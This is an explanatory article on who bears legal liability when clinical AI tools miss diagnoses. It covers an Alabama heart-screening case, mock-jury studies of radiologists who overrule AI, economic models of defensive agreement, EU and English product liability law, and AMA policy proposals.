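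Software also has an advantage over a human witness, because an expert can run the man's scan through the same tool again, or through a later version, whereas nobody can make a doctor repeat last year's judgement. But this works only if the hospital kept the scan and recorded which version of the tool it used.

### Heart-screening software in Alabama

US commentators often cite the Alabama Supreme Court case *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (2023), although the software involved may have used simple rules instead of machine learning. Joshua Sampson, 29, died of an inherited heart condition weeks after a screening programme reported that his heart measurements were normal. The programme included up to 31 tests. HeartWise's proprietary software compared the results with protocols developed by a specialist at the University of Minnesota and labelled each result normal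 or abnormal.

Sampson's father had died of a congenital heart defect at 56, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. In August 2015 Sampson went to Isaac Health, a clinic licensed to use the HeartWise programme. Its staff tested him and sent the measurements to HeartWise in Texas, where employees entered them into the software. One of the clinic's doctors testified that HeartWise did not receive the ultrasound images and that nobody interpreted them before Sampson died. His mother testified that a nurse practitioner had in effect told him he was healthy, and he collapsed 17 days after that conversation.

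His widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and the two doctors who owned it. The trial judge ruled for all of them without a trial, but the Supreme Court reversed part of that ruling.

| Claim | Defendant | Supreme Court's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Clinic and doctors | Revived, because they had never asked the judge to dismiss it |
| Negligence | HeartWise | Rejected |
| Fraud | HeartWise | Revived, because a jury could find that its website had helped persuade Sampson to go |
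| Fraud | Clinic | Rejected, because he saw the HeartWise material there only after arriving for his appointment |

The court rejected the negligence claim against HeartWise for several reasons. The licensing agreement left final decisions about patient care to the clinic, so its doctors were responsible for interpreting scans and referring patients to a specialist. HeartWise was responsible for entering the data correctly and for having accurate protocols, but the widow had neither alleged nor shown evidence that it failed at either. Her own cardiologist testified that the programme was meant for people in their fifties and that the clinic should not have put Sampson through it. The errors she did allege were also errors of medical care. Alabama has a separate malpractice law for those, and she had conceded that it didn't apply to HeartWise.

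*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the developer wasn't liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. But the court also held HeartWise responsible for the accuracy of its protocols, so the licence might not have protected the company if the widow had shown that the protocols were wrong. The fraud claim also survived. HeartWise had promised in a brochure to eliminate "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis", but told the court that its programme was for screening, not diagnosis. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the company's advertising was false.

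The widow relied on negligence and fraud, so the court did not decide whether the software was a defective product either. Another family might claim that it was, but they would need the evidence missing here. If the software used fixed cut-offs, a court could order the company to disclose them and a cardiologist could judge whether they were sensible. The cardiologist could learn very little from a neural network's weights, so the family would need records of how it had performed on people with the same heart condition.

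### How mock jurors judge a doctor who overrules AI

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues tested how AI affects jurors' view of a doctor in a study published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. According to 2 Minute Medicine, 1,334 US adults read about a radiologist sued for missing either a brain bleed or a lung cancer, then judged whether he had met his duty of care to the patient. Some versions involved no AI. In others, the AI had either missed the abnormality too or flagged it, and some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong.

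The table shows how many participants sided with the patient when they weren't told the AI's error rate. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) gives the figures for cases in which the AI had flagged the abnormality. The comparison figures are from AZmed, which sells AI for radiology.

| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
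| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

If the ten groups were about the same size, each had roughly 133 people. The true effect of the AI's alarm could then be from about 11 to 34 percentage points for the bleed and about 4 to 26 for the cancer.

The radiologist missed the same abnormality in both versions. It's reasonable to judge him somewhat more harshly if he was warned, because a warning is a reason to look again. But the participants knew this warning was right, and he didn't. They also saw none of the false alarms that a radiologist correctly dismisses in an ordinary week.

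Participants were more lenient toward the radiologist when they learned how often the AI was wrong. AZmed reports that the share siding with the patient in the brain-bleed case fell from 72.9% to 48.8% when participants learned that half of the AI's alarms were false. When the AI had also missed the bleed, the share fell from a half to a third if participants learned how often its all-clears were wrong, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

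The leniency about false alarms is odd. If half of the alarms are false, a patient whose scan sets one off has an even chance of a brain bleed, which is a very good reason to look again. The participants may have taken the figure as a sign that the AI was unreliable. A radiologist's lawyer would still want to show a real jury such a figure, but could do so only if somebody had measured it.

In March 2026 the team published a follow-up in *Nature Health* that varied what the radiologist did. A preprint of the study, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, describes a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. The radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Doctors then gave the patient t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug, which worsened the bleeding and caused irreversible damage (*AI Double Reads May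 Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability*, AJMC, 2026).

Some of the 282 participants read that the radiologist had examined the scan once and found no bleed despite the AI's alarm. Others read that he had examined it first without the AI and then with it, and had reached the same conclusion both times. Participants sided with the patient more often when the radiologist had examined the scan only once. Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) puts the relative difference at almost 50%. A rise from 50% to 75%, for example, is a relative difference of 50%.

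The second reading didn't help this patient, but it gave participants evidence that the radiologist had taken care. However, at one extra minute per scan, second readings add an hour to the day of a radiologist who reads 60 scans.

These studies can't predict how often real patients would win, because participants read a short description, while real jurors hear competing experts and reach a verdict together. Participants were also asked only about the radiologist, so the results don't show how they would have divided the blame if the hospital and the maker had been in court too.

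### Why blame falls on the nearest person

Elish's "moral crumple zone" is a person who takes the blame for an accident and so protects the technology they were using, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot had switched off, so the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable readings. They made serious mistakes, but the design of the automation had helped put them in that position.

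Lawyers and doctors use the term "liability sink" for a clinician who is held liable for a machine's errors. Medical Protection, a UK non-profit that defends doctors, warns that doctors who reject good AI advice may face a negligence claim, and that those who follow bad advice become "the obvious target for a damages claim" (quoted in Phillips, 2026, *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*).

Some of the reasons are practical. The patient has met the doctor, whose name is in the medical record, and may never have heard of the software company. Phillips points out that the company may be abroad or insolvent. Its contract may leave every medical decision to the doctor, as HeartWise's did. The contract may also include an indemnification clause, in which the customer promises to cover the company's losses if a patient sues.

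Suing a maker can also be expensive, because the patient needs experts who can examine the product. Wei and colleagues cite a study that found only 547 product liability cases across 25 EU countries between 2000 and 2016, about 32 a year for all products. They expect patients to sue the doctor or hospital even when the AI caused the harm, because that claim is easier to prove.

Bettelheim quotes Johns Hopkins researchers who wrote in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator" because people think the operator controls the technology. According to the researchers, people consistently considered doctors more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

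The person closest to the harm may still deserve the blame. In the Alabama case, the evidence suggested that the clinic had chosen an unsuitable test and left the ultrasound images unread. The worry about crumple zones applies to doctors who could not reasonably have known that the tool was wrong. When a tool is autonomous, there is no doctor to blame for the individual result, so it is more important that a company accepts liability, as the maker of LumineticsCore does.

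### When liability rewards agreement

Wei and colleagues built a simple model to show how liability could affect a doctor's decisions. They imagine an "Oracle", a tool that gives a diagnosis without an explanation. If the doctor agrees with it and both are wrong, she can argue that she wasn't careless, or that the tool misled her, so she may share liability with its maker or escape it. If she rejects a correct diagnosis from the tool, she alone is liable.

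Let *p* be the probability that the tool is right, *L* the doctor's loss if she alone is liable, and *s* the share of that loss she bears when she and the tool are both wrong. Her expected losses are

agreeing: (1 − p) × s × L

disagreeing: p × L

These are equal when p = s/(1 + s). If she would bear half the loss for a shared mistake, agreeing is safer for her whenever the tool is right more than a third of the time. Even if she would bear all of it, the threshold rises only to half. Almost any tool that regulators allow on the market should pass that mark, so a doctor who cared only about lawsuits would always agree. Wei and colleagues see this as a new form of *defensive medicine*, in which doctors act to avoid being sued rather than to help the patient.

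The mock-jury results suggest the incentive is real but weaker than this. In the brain-bleed case, 72.9% of participants blamed a radiologist who had disagreed with the AI and 50.0% blamed one who had agreed with it, so agreement was far from a complete defence. If those percentages reflect the risk of losing in court, *s* is about 0.69, and agreement is safer when the tool is right more than 41% of the time.

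The model also leaves out what the doctor knows about the patient. As with the breast biopsy, the relevant probability is how often the tool is right when the doctor disagrees with it.

Some mistakes also cost a doctor more in court than others, although the model treats them as equal. Suppose that a missed cancer would cost her 100 times as much as an unnecessary biopsy. Ordering the biopsy would then be legally safer whenever the chance of cancer was above 1 in 101, or about 1%. She would have good reason to follow nearly every alarm, but little reason to trust an all-clear if she had any suspicion of her own. Liability would therefore push her to order more tests rather than simply to agree with the tool. Bernstein similarly expects some radiologists to order extra scans to protect themselves, which would add to costs and to patients' anxiety.

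Wei and colleagues contrast the Oracle with an "AI Colleague", which explains its conclusions as well as a doctor could. The doctor is then fully liable if she accepts wrong advice or rejects right advice, because the explanation should have let her tell whether the advice was right. She can reduce her risk only by checking the advice. In the model, the doctor's diligence and the tool's explainability each range from 0 to 1. If the tool is right 70% of the time and perfectly explainable, checking is safer than automatic agreement for any doctor whose diligence is above 0.5. If its explainability is only 0.5, checking is safer only for a doctor whose diligence is above 0.81.

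These results depend on how much explanations help, which is assumed rather than measured. If a perfectly explainable tool is right 98% of the time, the formulas imply that a doctor with a diligence of 0.5 would catch 49% of its errors and wrongly reject only 1% of its correct advice. The clinicians in Jabbour's experiment got far less help from heat maps. If real explanations are closer to those heat maps, they could make doctors liable for errors they still can't detect.

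Makers would then have a legal reason to provide explanations, whether or not the explanations helped anyone. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that explanations move responsibility to the doctor, but consider this an advantage because it gives her more control. They make an exception for explanations that misrepresent how the tool reached its conclusion. If a diligent doctor couldn't have noticed the misrepresentation, the maker could be solely liable. But a patient would first have to prove this, probably by paying an expert to experiment on the tool.

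### Product liability in the EU

The EU has rewritten its product liability law to make this kind of proof easier. Directive 2024/2853 treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it is built into a machine or supplied separately. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Older tools remain under the previous rules, although a substantial update may bring them under the new ones.

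Under the directive, a patient who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the maker to disclose what it knows. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and protect trade secrets. A patient can then rely on several presumptions, which the maker may try to rebut:

- The court presumes a defect if the maker doesn't disclose the evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
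- The court presumes that a known defect caused the harm if the harm is typical of that defect.
- If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the court presumes a defect, causation or both, provided the patient shows that they are likely.

The directive's introductory text adds that people suing over an AI system don't have to explain how its features make their case hard to prove. The man with the missed lung cancer could therefore rely on evidence that the tool performs badly on patients like him. Opacity might even count against the maker, because a company that can't explain its own network may struggle to rebut a presumption about what the network did.

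An injured patient's claim would still depend on the definition of a defect. Under European law, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. Wei and colleagues doubt whether an algorithm that misses a lesion meets this definition, because its problem may be poor performance rather than a lack of safety. The EU Product Liability Directive partly resolves this doubt by requiring courts to consider any failure to prevent harm when that is a product's whole purpose. A cancer-screening tool arguably fits that description, but courts have yet to decide how many cancers it may miss before it counts as defective.

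The directive doesn't change what patients must prove to show that a doctor or hospital was negligent. The European Commission proposed a separate law to make claims based on fault easier in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025. Those claims still depend on each country's own rules.

### Liability in England and Wales

Patients in England and Wales have a weaker claim against the maker. Phillips reports that courts have held that software is not a "product" under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, so a patient harmed by a stand-alone AI program can't use the Act's strict liability rules. In a draft statement on AI harms published in early 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on how English law applies to new technology, took the view that the Act would cover AI inside a physical product such as a smart fridge. By the same reasoning, a patient might have a claim under the Act if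 a faulty program came built into a scanner, but not if the hospital had bought the program separately.

The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms, plans to review this area. Until the law changes, most patients will have to prove negligence. The taskforce sees an advantage in negligence law because courts can examine what everyone in the supply chain did. A court could blame both a hospital trust for buying a tool without checking it and the maker for exaggerating how well it worked. Phillips thinks someone on the hospital's purchasing side must owe patients and doctors a duty to assess and monitor the tool, even if individual doctors have no time to do so.

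This flexibility also makes the outcome hard to predict, because English courts have not built up case law on medical AI. When judges decide what a reasonable doctor would have done, they consider guidance from professional bodies. Phillips suggests those bodies could influence the standard by saying what doctors should check before accepting an AI's advice and what hospitals should check before buying a tool.

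### Who doctors, hospitals and makers think should pay

The AMA has tried to influence the US rules in a similar way, publishing a framework in October 2026 that divides liability for clinical AI among doctors, developers and health systems. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts. The AMA's separate framework for agentic AI would assign responsibility based partly on control and knowledge. In the Alabama case, that approach would make the clinic answerable for choosing whom to screen and HeartWise for the accuracy of its protocols, which is close to what the court decided.

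On 9 November the AMA's House of Delegates went further. NewsBreak reports that its new policy would make the vendor, manufacturer or distributor liable when a defective AI product harms a patient. According to Bettelheim, the AMA wants laws that protect doctors who used a tool as intended, and that hold hospitals, insurers and others responsible if they required the use of a tool that caused a harmful error. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

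The AMA represents doctors, so it naturally wants others to pay. Its argument is strongest when the doctor couldn't have checked the tool. In one of its examples, an AI system recommends a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the doctor can't verify the inputs. The maker or the hospital is better placed to prevent that error, and a doctor's insurance shouldn't have to cover it.

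The policy would also protect doctors who decline to follow an AI's advice, which could leave some patients with nobody to sue. Suppose a tool correctly flags a brain bleed and the radiologist dismisses the alarm. The maker isn't liable, because its tool was right, and the hospital isn't liable if it left the choice to the radiologist. If the law also protected the radiologist, the patient would have no claim against anyone. Lawmakers could avoid this by protecting doctors only from the accusation that they should have followed the AI's advice, while still letting patients sue over a careless reading of the scan.

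A patient could also go uncompensated when a tool errs no more often than advertised. If the product isn't defective and the doctor used it as intended, neither the company nor the doctor is liable under the AMA's approach. Malpractice law often leaves patients uncompensated too when a competent doctor makes an honest mistake. But a company selling a tool to hundreds of hospitals can estimate how many patients the tool will harm and could add the cost of compensating them to the price.

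State laws may also affect who pays. In 2026 California passed a law requiring health facilities to make sure clinicians keep their independent judgement when they use clinical AI, according to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026). A hospital that pressed its doctors to accept a tool's advice might therefore find it harder to blame them for following it.

Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how AI systems perform. They argue that the "black box" nature of many systems makes flaws hard for hospitals to identify, Bettelheim reports. They have a point about the inside of a network, but a hospital can use its own patients' records, which the vendor may not have, to find out how many cancers a tool missed there without understanding how the tool works.

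AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, has urged the FDA to keep its current methods for evaluating devices that use generative AI, and to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Monitoring costs money, but it also measures the error rates that patients need to prove a defect and that doctors need to defend overruling a tool.
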